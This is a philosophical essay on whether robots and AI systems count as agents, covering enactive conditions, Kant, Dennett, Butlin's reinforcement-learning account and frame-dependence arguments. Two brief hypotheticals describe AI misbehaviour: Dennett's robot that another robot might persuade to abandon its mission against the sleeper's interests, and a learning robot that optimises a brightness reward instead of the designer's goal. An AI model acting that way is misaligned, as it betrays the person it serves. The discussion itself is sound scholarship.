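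Longin relied on these same two tests to argue that AI systems satisfy interactional asymmetry. He reasoned that they use computational resources and can be the statistically significant reason for a change in their environment. His argument therefore doesn't show that they meet the condition as Barandiaran and colleagues define it, although they might meet it for other reasons.

### Changing the terms of the coupling

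In place of causes, Barandiaran and colleagues refer to modulation, which means changing the conditions under which a system and its environment affect each other. They express this in three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)
d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)
Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations describe a coupled system and environment, as Beer's did, but add *Q*, which stands for all the conditions and constraints on the coupling, such as solid ground under someone's feet. The third equation means that the system's state changes some of those conditions, *p*, over some interval *T*. The asymmetry is that the environment has no matching equation.

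While the diver stands on the cliff, the rock holds her up. She tenses and straightens her legs, which changes *S*, and as a result the rock no longer supports her, which is the change in *p*. She then has little control over her path, but she put herself into free fall, whereas when a person slips, something else removes the support. A gliding bird likewise changes how the wind acts on it by tilting its wings.

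The same leg movements ten metres back from the edge would only have carried the diver across the rock. So whether a movement counts as a dive depends on the rest of *Q*. A dive also takes time. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to modulate its coupling constantly or to control every condition. The environment may also change *p* occasionally, as when a ledge crumbles. But an agent must change *p* systematically and repeatedly, even if it can only do so by breaking off an interaction.

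### A parameter or a variable

The lamp robot seems to meet this condition when it rolls onto the dock, because its own movement starts the current. But whether it meets the condition depends on how someone writes the equations.

Let *B* be the battery's charge. Suppose the robot uses 2 units of charge a minute and the dock supplies 10. One modeller treats the contact as a parameter, *c*, which is 0 when the contacts are open and 1 when they are closed:

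d*B*/d*t* = 10*c* − 2

In this model, the robot changes *c* from 0 to 1 and so alters the terms of its coupling with the room. Another modeller leaves out *c* and uses the robot's distance from the dock, *x*, which is a variable like any other:

d*B*/d*t* = *g*(*x*) − 2

Here *g*(*x*) is 10 when *x* is 0, and 0 everywhere else. In both models, the battery loses 2 units a minute away from the dock and gains 8 units a minute on it. The models always make the same predictions about the battery, but in the second model the robot changes no parameter, and the variables are only coupled in the ordinary way.

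Barandiaran and colleagues admit in their conclusions that the distinction between changing a parameter and coupling two variables is "often a matter of choice for the modeler", and that a principled way to draw it would be highly desirable. Earlier, they suggest that nobody can restore the symmetry by turning certain constraints into variables, and give the diver's relation to the cliff edge as an example. But a modeller can treat the rock's push on the diver's feet as a force that depends on where she is, just as *g*(*x*) makes the current depend on where the robot is. Barandiaran and colleagues think real progress probably requires connecting asymmetry with norms.

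They would need that connection anyway, because changing the conditions under which a thing and its surroundings affect each other is not enough to count as acting. A river that repeatedly breaks its banks changes those conditions for itself and its valley, but this is not usually called an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent must modulate its coupling with its environment as a whole, without one part acting as a central controller. They regard a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest is in, as an external constraint. This seems to count against the lamp robot, whose crossed wires steer it to the lamp in the same way whether its battery is full or nearly empty. But they also say they don't know how to classify reflexes, which can benefit an animal while operating independently of the rest of it. If a reflex such as blinking can be an animal's own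 action, fixed wiring alone doesn't disqualify a robot.

### Success and failure

The normativity condition requires an agent to regulate its interactions according to a norm that it generates or has made its own. A planet has no such norm, because it can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium can fail, because it continues to exist only if its chemical reactions occur in certain ways. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's remark about metabolism, that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". They don't accept an observer's opinion that a system is doing well as a substitute for the system's own norm.

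On this account, the norm need not come from inside the agent. A person can take a norm from her society if she acts according to it, can succeed or fail, and is affected by the result.

They applied their three conditions to five cases. The last row of the table applies them to the lamp robot.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does it generate the norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
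| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, its organization doesn't drive the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the movement answers to no norm of hers | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, its body needs to stay within a temperature range | No |
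| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes, swimming supports its self-maintenance | Yes |
| Lamp robot | Only if a ring of activities is enough | Yes, if the dock contact is a parameter | Not the score, and the need for charge is disputed | Not as Barandiaran and colleagues intend the term |

The cell, the patient and the kitten each lack one condition, which is a good way to show that the conditions are separate. But none of the five cases is much like a working robot. The tremor serves no norm, whereas the lamp robot does what somebody wants. A guide dog would be a closer comparison. It is an active source of its behaviour, and it stops at kerbs because its trainers wanted it to. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the dog has made this norm its own, since it can fail and the failure affects it, but they would then have to explain why a robot can't do the same.

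### Kant on trees and watches

The idea that an organism's purposes are its own, while a machine's belong to its maker, owes much to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant compared an organism with a watch. One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't produce it. A watch doesn't replace its missing parts, repair itself or make more watches. Its parts fit together because a watchmaker had an idea of the whole and built them to match it, so the cause of its form lies outside it.

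Kant called an organism such as a tree a natural purpose because it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance, and it produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces its leaves, and it dies if it loses them too often. Kant thought an organism had a power to form itself, while a watch had only the power to move.

Modern theories of closure develop one part of this contrast, how an organism's parts produce one another. The claim about robots' goals relies on the other part, where a thing's purpose comes from. A watch's purpose, for example, comes from someone who wanted to tell the time.

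Kant was more cautious than many of his successors. He thought that people can't make sense of organisms through mechanical laws alone, so they have to judge them as if their parts served ends. He held that this principle guides research without establishing what organisms are in themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and hold that an organism's norms are facts about its organization. In one way, Kant's account gives a watch's purpose firmer support than a tree's, because the watchmaker certainly had a purpose in mind, whereas we have to suppose the tree's purpose in order to study it.

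### The designer's criterion

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that robots aren't agents:

1. An agent acts under norms of its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if failing to meet it matters to the system.
3. A robot succeeds or fails by its designer's performance criterion, and failing to meet that criterion leaves the robot unchanged.
4. So the norm is not the robot's own, and the robot is not an agent.

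Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, similarly complains that researchers measure artificial intelligence by tasks that are irrelevant to the system itself. One of Sims's examples is a machine that correctly recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid damage from them, until one destroys it.

Dennett's example of the coin mechanism in an American drinks machine fits the argument even better. The mechanism is there to accept quarters, so it makes a mistake if it accepts a worthless metal disc. But standard machines can't distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. If a drinks business owner chooses the mechanism for use in Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, though nothing inside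 the mechanism has changed. Similarly, two designers can score the same run of the lamp robot differently.

The first premise can survive the objection that people often serve other people's goals, provided that an agent can act under someone else's norm through one of its own. A courier who doesn't care whether a stranger's letter arrives still has her own reason to deliver it, such as keeping her job. The lamp robot has no such reason unless recharging provides one. The other premises are harder to defend.

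### Goals that don't serve survival

If failure matters to a system only when it threatens the system's survival, the second premise excludes some clear cases of human action. A hunger striker's goal is her own even though pursuing it could kill her. Sims uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance, and notes that it can diverge from what a person is concerned about. In Sims's example, the person wants to live, but the systems of an ageing body gradually fail to keep themselves going. The hunger striker's case is the reverse, because her body still tends to maintain itself while she refuses food.

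Barandiaran and colleagues accept that not all norms concern survival, and suggest that some come from a need to maintain habits, coherence or psychological stability. A hunger striker's body would benefit if she ate, but eating might undermine some of the commitments that organize her life. Abandoning the strike could therefore matter to her because it would disrupt a part of her organization other than her metabolism.

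Someone can also fail without being affected. Suppose a woman plants an oak for her grandchildren and dies the next year. A decade later a drought kills the tree. Her plan has failed, but the failure can't affect her. A defender of the second premise could answer that if she had known, she would have cared and done something about it, such as planting another tree. On this weaker reading, a norm is a system's own if the system is disposed to respond when it detects failure.

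The lamp robot still fails this test, at least for the designer's score, because it never registers that score. But an engineer could add a device that registers the score and adjusts the steering, so the weaker reading does not exclude all robots. A defender who wants to exclude them all has to require more than a response to failure, but not so much that the requirement also excludes the hunger striker and the woman with the oak.

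### A robot that guards a sleeper

The third premise also assumes that it matters whose criterion a robot meets. Dennett challenged this with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate until 2401. The sleeper's capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and nobody alive today will be there to look after it. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a road through it. So the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger.

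The sleeper can't direct the robot, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other robots of the same kind may compete with it for fuel, and it would have to work out when to cooperate with them. As conditions changed, it would form smaller goals of its own, some of which might take a century to achieve. It might even act against the sleeper's interests, for instance if another robot persuaded it to give up its mission and serve a different one.

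Dennett's opponents held that the robot's states would have only the derived intentionality that Searle allowed machines. Dennett replied that people's states would then have only derived intentionality too. If the robot's goals aren't its own because an earlier design process set them, then people's goals aren't their own either. He drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that bodies are "survival machines" for genes. Genes can't respond quickly or intelligently to the world, but evolution has produced bodies that can, much as the sleeper produced the robot.

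In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being surprised that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. But one can accept the biology and still reject the comparison between robots and animals. The sleeper wanted to stay alive and built the robot for that purpose, whereas natural selection has no wants and, as Dennett himself stressed, no foresight. The robot's goal therefore belongs to someone else in a way that an animal's doesn't.

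This difference is real, but it may not help the argument. A parent may raise a child to run the family farm, and the child may come to share that goal. The goal is then the child's own, even though the parent had it first. Likewise, the fact that a designer wanted something can't by itself rule out the robot having the same goal.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, because they don't base an organism's norms on its origin. They want to explain agency without reducing it to the "selfishness" of a replicating molecule. A bacterium needs sugar because of how its metabolism works now, and it would need sugar whatever had produced it. On this view, Dennett is right that having a designer doesn't disqualify a robot, but the robot must be organized so that some outcomes are good or bad for it. The sleeper's robot would look for fuel and avoid damage, so it might come much closer to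 meeting this condition than the drinks machine. Whether the third premise is true of a robot then depends on how that robot works.

### A robot that learns from failure

The other half of the third premise, that failure leaves a robot unchanged, is false of many machines. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained this way are agents.

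One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward the system can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. After each action, it compares this estimate with what happened:

error = reward now + *γ* × best estimate for the next action − old estimate

It then moves the old estimate in the direction of the error. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a learning version of the lamp robot starts in a hallway. If it turns left, it reaches a window, where it gets a reward of 1 and the trip ends. If it turns right, it reaches a doorway and gets nothing, but it can then go on to the lamp for a reward of 10. All its estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the robot moves each estimate by half the error. On its first two trips it happens to turn right.

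| Trip | Move | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallway to doorway | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Doorway to lamp | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Hallway to doorway | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Doorway to lamp | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

Turning left can never be worth more than 1, so after two trips the robot's estimates favour the doorway because it leads to the lamp, even though the doorway itself gives no immediate reward. If someone then takes the lamp away, the next attempt to reach it produces an error of −7.5, which lowers the estimate from 7.5 to 3.75. The failure has changed the robot, and further failures will eventually change what it does.

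Butlin's account builds on that of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a neural network that learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories, but Butlin thinks AlexNet clearly isn't an agent. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner isn't given the right answer, and its output affects the situation it faces next. Butlin therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to how outputs contribute to success over a whole episode of interaction.

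The ordinary lamp robot fails this requirement because it has learned nothing. Butlin says the same of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze. The learning version passes, and would still pass if an engineer froze its estimates after training, because its actions would result from the right sort of learning. So Butlin does not require an agent to keep learning from its failures. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that some reinforcement learners, those that use a model of their environment to search ahead, can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

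An opponent could grant that failure changes the learning robot but deny that it matters to the robot, since a robot dented by a wall has also changed. But the dent needn't affect how the robot drives, whereas the lower estimate makes the learning robot less likely to return to the place where it failed. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that is "relevant for its continued activity". The learning robot seems to meet this condition if it is read literally.

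They still exclude it because they reject "optimization according to an externally fixed function" as a model of agency, and the designer chose the rewards. But animals don't choose what they find rewarding either. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada holds that a designer or biology has to specify the reward function in advance, and that this function fixes what matters for the agent. Dennett's comparison between design and evolution therefore also applies here.

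The reward can also differ from the designer's criterion. Suppose the designer wants the robot near the lamp but rewards it for the brightness its sensors register. A visitor leaves a strong torch in the corner, and the robot learns to sit beside it. The robot's score on the designer's criterion drops to zero, but it still does well by the reward, which is the standard that shaped its behaviour. The designer chose the reward too, but unlike the score, it is more than an opinion about the robot because it explains what the robot does.

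### Objectives fixed in advance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that the AI systems of their time, including those trained by reinforcement learning, had even basic agency. They define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts itself and its movements to survive. In their view, an AI system only appears to have goals, because its designers specified in advance what it should optimise.

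Formosa and colleagues use three criteria for agency from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: interacting with the environment, acting without constant external direction, and changing behaviour through experience. The learning lamp robot seems to meet all three to a modest degree. They also object that AI systems remain static after training, but this is false of a robot that continues to learn. Their case therefore depends mostly on the claim that goals set in advance aren't a system's own. The bacterium doesn't fit this claim well, since it didn't choose to pursue survival.

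They also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes "values" that the systems can't critically revise. They make this comparison when discussing full autonomy, which involves reflecting on one's own values, and it is somewhat persuasive there. But it doesn't support their claim about basic agency, because a person whose upbringing left her unable to question her values still acts when she cooks a meal or runs from a fire.

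Formosa and colleagues could make a stronger case by relying on what the goal does for the system. A bacterium that reaches sugar gets what it needs to keep existing, whereas the learning robot that reaches the window gets a number, which would be the same even if the robot were about to fall apart. This is close to what Sims means by self-concern. The difference would then lie in what depends on success, regardless of who set the goal. Engineers might also be able to remove this difference. Sims hopes they can build something like genuine self-concern into machines, and Formosa and colleagues leave open whether artificial systems could have basic agency without consciousness.

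However, the hunger striker is again a problem for a defender who makes survival the test. If a goal can be hers even though it threatens her life, a robot's goal can't fail to be its own merely because it doesn't help the robot survive. The defender would need to show that the hunger striker's goal helps maintain some other organization in her, and that the learning robot has nothing comparable.

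### A duplicate that nobody designed

Butlin and Barandiaran and colleagues all think that a system can have norms that don't depend on an observer, but they disagree about where such norms come from. To see the difference, suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together wheels, wires, sensors and a battery and by chance makes an exact duplicate of the original lamp robot. The duplicate rolls into a room and steers towards a lamp there.

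Nobody designed the duplicate, so it has no designer's criterion to meet. But that doesn't give it a norm of its own. Its wheels turn as the original's do, and nothing else about it makes reaching the lamp a success. If someone finds it and starts scoring it, it will have a performance criterion without having changed. So the presence of a designer didn't prevent the original robot from having its own norms. If the original lacks them, something must be missing from its history or its organization.

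If the storm duplicated the learning robot after training, the duplicate would have the same estimates stored in its memory but no history of learning or selection. Butlin thinks a system's goals depend on such a history. He accepts a similar conclusion about the "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would walk and talk like anybody else, but on Butlin's view he would not be an agent straight away.

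Barandiaran and colleagues judge a system by how it is organized now, so they have to give the same verdict on any two physically identical systems in the same surroundings.

| System | Norms from history (Butlin) | Norms from present organization (Barandiaran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Original lamp robot | Not an agent, because it hasn't learned | Not an agent |
| Chance duplicate of it | Not an agent | Not an agent |
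| Learning robot after training | Agent | Not an agent, if its only norm is the designer's reward |
| Chance duplicate of the trained robot | Not an agent at first | Same verdict as on the trained robot |
| Swampman | Not an agent at first | Agent |

Swampman is a problem for the history account. He would get hungry, look for food and suffer if he didn't find any, and it is hard to believe that none of his actions are his own just because he lacks a history. Defenders can reply that intuitions about such an improbable accident are weak evidence.

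The history account is better at explaining malfunction. A heart that has been defective since birth is still supposed to pump blood, even though it contributes nothing to the body's present organization. According to the history account, hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so this one is failing to do what hearts are for. If only the present organization counts, it is harder to explain why the defective heart is malfunctioning and is not just tissue that doesn't pump.

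Under either account, whether a system has norms of its own is intrinsic in Searle's sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone describing or using the system. The robot's training happened whether or not anyone remembers it. But in the history account, norms depend on the system's past as well as its present make-up, so an engineer couldn't tell by examining the trained robot and its duplicate which one was the agent.

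A factory might train one robot and copy its estimates into a thousand others. The copies never learned anything themselves, but their behaviour results from the first robot's learning, so Butlin's definition seems to include them. The factory could instead record what the trained robot does in every situation and use supervised learning to make a different controller imitate it. Butlin says that such an imitator is not an agent, because its own learning wasn't sensitive to the later effects of its actions. Yet the imitator's behaviour also comes from the first robot's learning, through the recordings. To decide whether a robot from this factory was an agent, Butlin would need to know whether the factory had copied the estimates or the behaviour, even if both kinds of robot drove to the lamp in the same way.

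## The argument that agency is always relative to a frame of reference

Butlin disagrees with Barandiaran and colleagues about where norms come from, but they all think that some systems are agents regardless of how anyone describes them. Other writers deny this. They argue that nobody can determine whether something is an agent without first choosing how to describe it, and that this applies to a bacterium as much as to the lamp robot.

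### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), held that whether something is an agent depends on a "level of abstraction". They defined this in a report from the same year, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, as a finite set of observables. An observable is a variable together with its possible values and a statement of what it represents. For example, a wine taster might record a wine's colour and acidity, while a buyer records its region and price. Both records can be accurate, but the buyer's won't show whether the wine tastes sharp.

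Their three criteria, which Formosa and colleagues borrowed, all concern changes of state. At a given level of abstraction, an agent must be:

- interactive, which means that it can respond to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomous, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptable, which means that it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Someone who watches a stone with the naked eye for ten seconds, from ten metres away, will find that it isn't interactive. But the stone absorbs sunlight by day, gives off heat at night and erodes over the years, so a more patient observer would disagree. Similarly, a program that learns meets all three criteria for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) when an observer considers only its interactions with its environment. Someone who reads the code will find that the program simply follows rules,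 and Floridi and Sanders conclude that it isn't adaptable at that level of abstraction.

The lamp robot could cause the same disagreement. Suppose its motors weaken as the battery runs down, so that a light reading of 10 gives a wheel speed of 20 when the battery is full and 10 when it is half full. A visitor who records only light and speed will see the same reading produce different speeds, and may conclude that the robot has changed its rule. The designer, who also records the charge as a fraction of a full battery, needs only one rule:

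speed = 2 × light × charge

The same is true of bacteria. *E. coli* gradually stops responding to a steady concentration of food because it chemically modifies its receptors. An observer who recorded only the food and the swimming would say that the cell's rule for responding to food had changed, but one who also recorded the state of the receptors could describe a single rule throughout.

The criteria are very easy to meet. By Floridi and Sanders's reasoning, even a swinging pendulum meets all three at a level of abstraction that includes air resistance and the whistling sound it makes. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them too, and denies that existing AI systems are agents in the way that humans and other organisms are. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) accepts levels of abstraction and uses them to distinguish computers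 from human moral agents. So the method doesn't by itself put robots and organisms in the same position.

### Redrawing the boundary around a family of cats

Barandiaran and colleagues denied that a kitten acts when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm, because the mother is the source of the movement. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, pointed out that an observer who treats the whole family as the system will find the source inside it. If the family has an identity of its own, it seems to meet all the conditions for agency. Cummins wanted to show that whether something counts as an agent depends on how the observer frames the scene, without insisting that the family is one. He conceded in a footnote that a mother and her kittens may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which would weaken the example.

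The concession matters because an observer can draw a line around the family without making its members depend on one another. The kittens need their mother's milk and warmth. Their suckling keeps her milk flowing, but her heart and lungs would keep working without them. Since most of the mother's processes don't need the kittens, the family as a whole isn't a self-maintaining network by the closure test.

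Even if the family were an agent, the verdict on the kitten would be the same, because the kitten still didn't move itself. A kitten might weigh 300 grams and its family 5 kilograms, but that doesn't make weight observer-relative. People just have to say which system they are weighing.

Cummins also questioned how Barandiaran and colleagues treat the Parkinson's tremor, which they attribute sometimes to the body and sometimes to the person. He attributed it to a subsystem of the body that has begun to oscillate when it would normally settle into rest, and compared it with a male praying mantis that keeps copulating after losing its head. If Cummins is right, the patient isn't the source of the tremor, and one entry in the 2009 table is wrong. The conclusion would still hold, because the tremor isn't the patient's action on either account.

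Cummins's objection to the word "modulate" is more serious. Barandiaran and colleagues define an active source as a system that modulates its coupling with its environment. Cummins replied that modulating seems to require a modulator, which would make this a circular definition of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that their equations describe only a system whose state changes certain conditions. But a river that bursts its banks also fits that description, so they would then need norms to exclude it.

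Cummins also complained that writers in the enactive tradition, including Barandiaran and colleagues, keep returning to a caricature of a bacterium. This tradition explains mind through the self-maintaining activity of living things. The caricatured bacterium has one glucose sensor and two ways of moving, one in a steady direction and one without a steady direction. Its likelihood of switching between them depends on whether the glucose level is rising or falling. Nothing in this mechanism distinguishes the bacterium from a designed machine. He argued that scientists call it an agent because they adopt its perspective and understand that swimming towards glucose helps to keep it alive.

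This is a good point about steering, since an engineer could give the lamp robot a similar mechanism and it would wander towards the lamp much as a bacterium wanders towards sugar. But the caricature leaves out most of the metabolism, on which Barandiaran and colleagues base the bacterium's norms. Cummins acknowledges that real bacteria are far more complex than the caricature, and he quotes Jonas's remark that food is "more than fuel", since an organism rebuilds itself from it.

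He didn't think every boundary was equally good either. In his view, people can ascribe autonomy disinterestedly by checking for organizational closure, although the result may change with the scale at which they look. When they call something an agent, they also take its side, with at least a little empathy. He thought a doubles team in tennis might count as an agent, but he saw no way to interpret all four players together as one. The likely reason is that the two teams are trying to beat each other, a fact about the players that doesn't depend on who is watching.

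### Four properties and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, developed the most general version of the argument. The group consists of sixteen researchers, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question through reinforcement learning. They start from the 2009 conditions but split normativity into two, having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that nobody can judge whether a system has any of the resulting four properties without making a choice. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame:

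1. a boundary between the system and everything else;
2. something against which to judge whether the system causes its own actions, such as a set of causal variables;
3. a principle for deciding whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal;
4. a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They call these commitments "arbitrary".

To illustrate the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of what she acts and observes with, or an object outside her, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program that uses a neural network, which processes its input in layers, could include all the layers and the random number generator, or only the last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that this choice can change important quantities, such as which policy, or way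 of choosing actions, is best. For example, if the early layers lie outside the agent, it has only their summary of the scene to work with and may not be able to do as well.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. In 2023, Kenton and others proposed a method for finding agents in a causal model and noted that its results depend on which variables the model includes. Abel and colleagues infer from this that in some cases one reasonable set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.

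Goals are a problem because people can explain any behaviour by some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Reinforcement learning provides a mathematical version of this problem. If every action earns a reward of zero, then every course of action has the same total:

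0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0

If a reward is defined so that no alternative to the system's behaviour would have earned more, then whatever the system does is consistent with maximising that reward. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful.

Whether a robot has the last property, adaptivity, depends on what counts as a change. The lamp robot changes its wheel speeds when the light changes, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But as first described, with a fixed *k*, it always produces the same speeds for the same light, so it doesn't meet a stricter standard that requires the rule itself to change.

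Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame because each of its essential properties is. They infer that any basic science of agency must account for frames. In reinforcement learning, this means that whether a program counts as an agent depends on the frame, so researchers can't determine it from the program's inputs and outputs alone. They also expect frames to affect how researchers understand the relation between agency and intelligence. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof, and they leave the mathematical definition of a frame and the principles for choosing one to later work.

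The argument about goals shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's reward, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about the reward. Two hypotheses fitted the lamp robot's ten turns equally well, but the observer could find out which was right by opening the robot. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". In any case, Barandiaran and colleagues derive a bacterium's norms from what its metabolism needs rather than from its movements, and Abel and colleagues don't explain why that need should depend on a frame of reference.

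Their argument about adaptivity depends on two meanings of the word: changing output in response to input, and changing the rule that determines the output. The lamp robot changes its output in response to light but doesn't change its rule, so whether it is adaptive has a definite answer once the meaning is specified.

Abel and colleagues' conclusion also goes further than their four claims, because it covers every measurement of agency in any system. They claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but they claim only that the source of action depends on the choice of variables in some cases. A bacterium might be an exception to the conclusion, but they don't discuss bacteria.

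### Three boundaries for a robot and three for a bacterium

We can test whether organisms and robots are in the same position by redrawing the boundary around one of each and comparing the results. The lamp robot could end at its chassis, or include the dock or the engineer who designed it and replaces its worn wheels. The bacterium's boundary could be its cell membrane, the edge of the drop of sugary water it lives in, or a line around the cell and the technician who feeds it. The table uses the stricter conditions, which require a system to maintain itself and regulate its interactions with its surroundings.

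| Boundary | Does the whole regulate its dealings with what lies outside? | Which parts inside maintain one another? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's chassis | Yes, if driving onto the dock counts | None | Not an agent |
| Chassis and dock | Yes, if starting to draw mains current counts | None | Not an agent |
| Robot and engineer | Yes, through the engineer | The engineer's | Contains an agent |
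| Cell | Yes, by swimming towards sugar | The cell's | Agent |
| Cell and drop of water | Hardly, because the swimming is now internal | The cell's | Contains an agent |
| Cell and technician | Yes, mostly through the technician | The cell's, and separately the technician's | Contains two agents |

In both cases, widening the boundary changes whether the system counts as an agent. A bacterium is an agent, but a bacterium together with its drop of water isn't, since the drop does very little to what lies outside it. A robot isn't an agent, but a robot together with its engineer has some claim to be one, because the engineer's score is no longer an external standard once the person who cares about it is part of the system. Anyone who looks only at whether each system counts as an agent will conclude that Cummins and Abel and colleagues are right, and that the organism has no advantage over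 the robot.

The bacterium and the robot differ in the maintenance column. Wherever someone draws the line around the bacterium, the same set of processes inside it maintain one another, and they stop at the membrane. The robot has no such set. One appears only when the line includes the engineer, and it consists of the processes in her own body. She would go on living if somebody scrapped the robot, so she doesn't need it as a cell's reactions need its membrane. If she lived on money from exhibiting the robot, each would depend on the other, and the pair would have a better claim to be one system.

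An experimenter could check this without deciding in advance where either system ends. If she removes the technician, the cell carries on until the sugar runs out. If she breaks the membrane, the reactions stop and the molecules disperse. If she removes the engineer, the robot keeps driving until its wheels wear out, and if she unscrews the chassis, it stops but its parts remain as they were.

This difference appears only on the stricter standard. The engineering definitions, which are based on whether a system senses its surroundings and acts on them, do not distinguish between a robot bounded by its chassis and a cell bounded by its membrane. The comparison also uses an isolated cell, which helps the defenders of organisms. As Cummins says, real bacteria are more social and more closely embedded in their surroundings, so in a colony the processes that maintain one another may not end neatly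 at each membrane.

### Relative but not arbitrary

A property can depend on a frame without depending on anyone's opinion. Suppose the lamp robot drives towards the front of a ferry at 0.2 metres per second, while the ferry sails at 10 metres per second. The robot's speed is 0.2 metres per second relative to the deck, and relative to the shore it is

10 + 0.2 = 10.2 metres per second

Neither figure is the robot's real speed. But neither would change if the ferry had no passengers, and a passenger who thought that the robot was moving at 3 metres per second relative to the deck would be wrong. Speed therefore differs from being a paperweight, which depends on observers. Agency could be relative to a boundary as speed is relative to a deck. It would then be frame-dependent without being observer-relative in Searle's sense, and Abel and colleagues' argument, even if it succeeded, wouldn't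 show that robots are agents only under an observer's description.

Some frames are also better than others. If the ferry brakes sharply, a robot that is free to roll will move forward along the deck, although nothing on the ferry has pushed it. An observer who uses the deck as her frame has to invent a force to explain this, but if she uses the shore, she can apply Newton's laws as they stand. The robot's motion therefore gives her a reason to prefer the shore, and the test with the cell membrane gives a similar reason to prefer one boundary of a bacterium to another.

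Abel and colleagues can't consistently treat all frames as equal. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they hope to find defensible principles for it and suggest predictive power as one possibility. If one frame predicts a system's behaviour better than another, that is a reason to choose it. Floridi and Sanders explicitly reject the idea that "anything goes" once people have stated their level of abstraction. They think levels can be ranked by how well they fit together, how fully they use the data, and how well they explain and predict. By this test, the designer who recorded the lamp robot's charge used a better level than the visitor who didn't, because she could predict the robot's speed.

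The comparison with speed has a weakness, though, because physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency. Floridi and Sanders offer something similar, a "gradient of abstractions", in which explicit relations connect several levels and behaviour must be consistent across them. In their example, one observer records a traffic light as red, amber or green, and another records the wavelength of its light. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so anyone can convert the wavelengths into colours.

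No one seems to have published a direct reply to Abel and colleagues yet, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) connects frames in this way for agency itself. Its example is an "actor-critic" program, in which the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actor is trained to get the highest prediction, and the critic is trained to make its predictions match the rewards. The program can be described as a game between two agents or as a single agent that seeks reward, and the paper treats the single-agent description as a valid simplification of the game.

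Whether the simpler, single-agent description works depends on the program. Suppose the actual reward is 1 for going left and 10 for going right. If the critic predicts these rewards correctly, the actor goes right, as a single agent seeking reward would. If the critic is badly trained and predicts 6 for left and 4 for right, the actor goes left, and the single-agent description gives the wrong prediction. An observer can use either description, but her choice doesn't affect how well the critic has learned.

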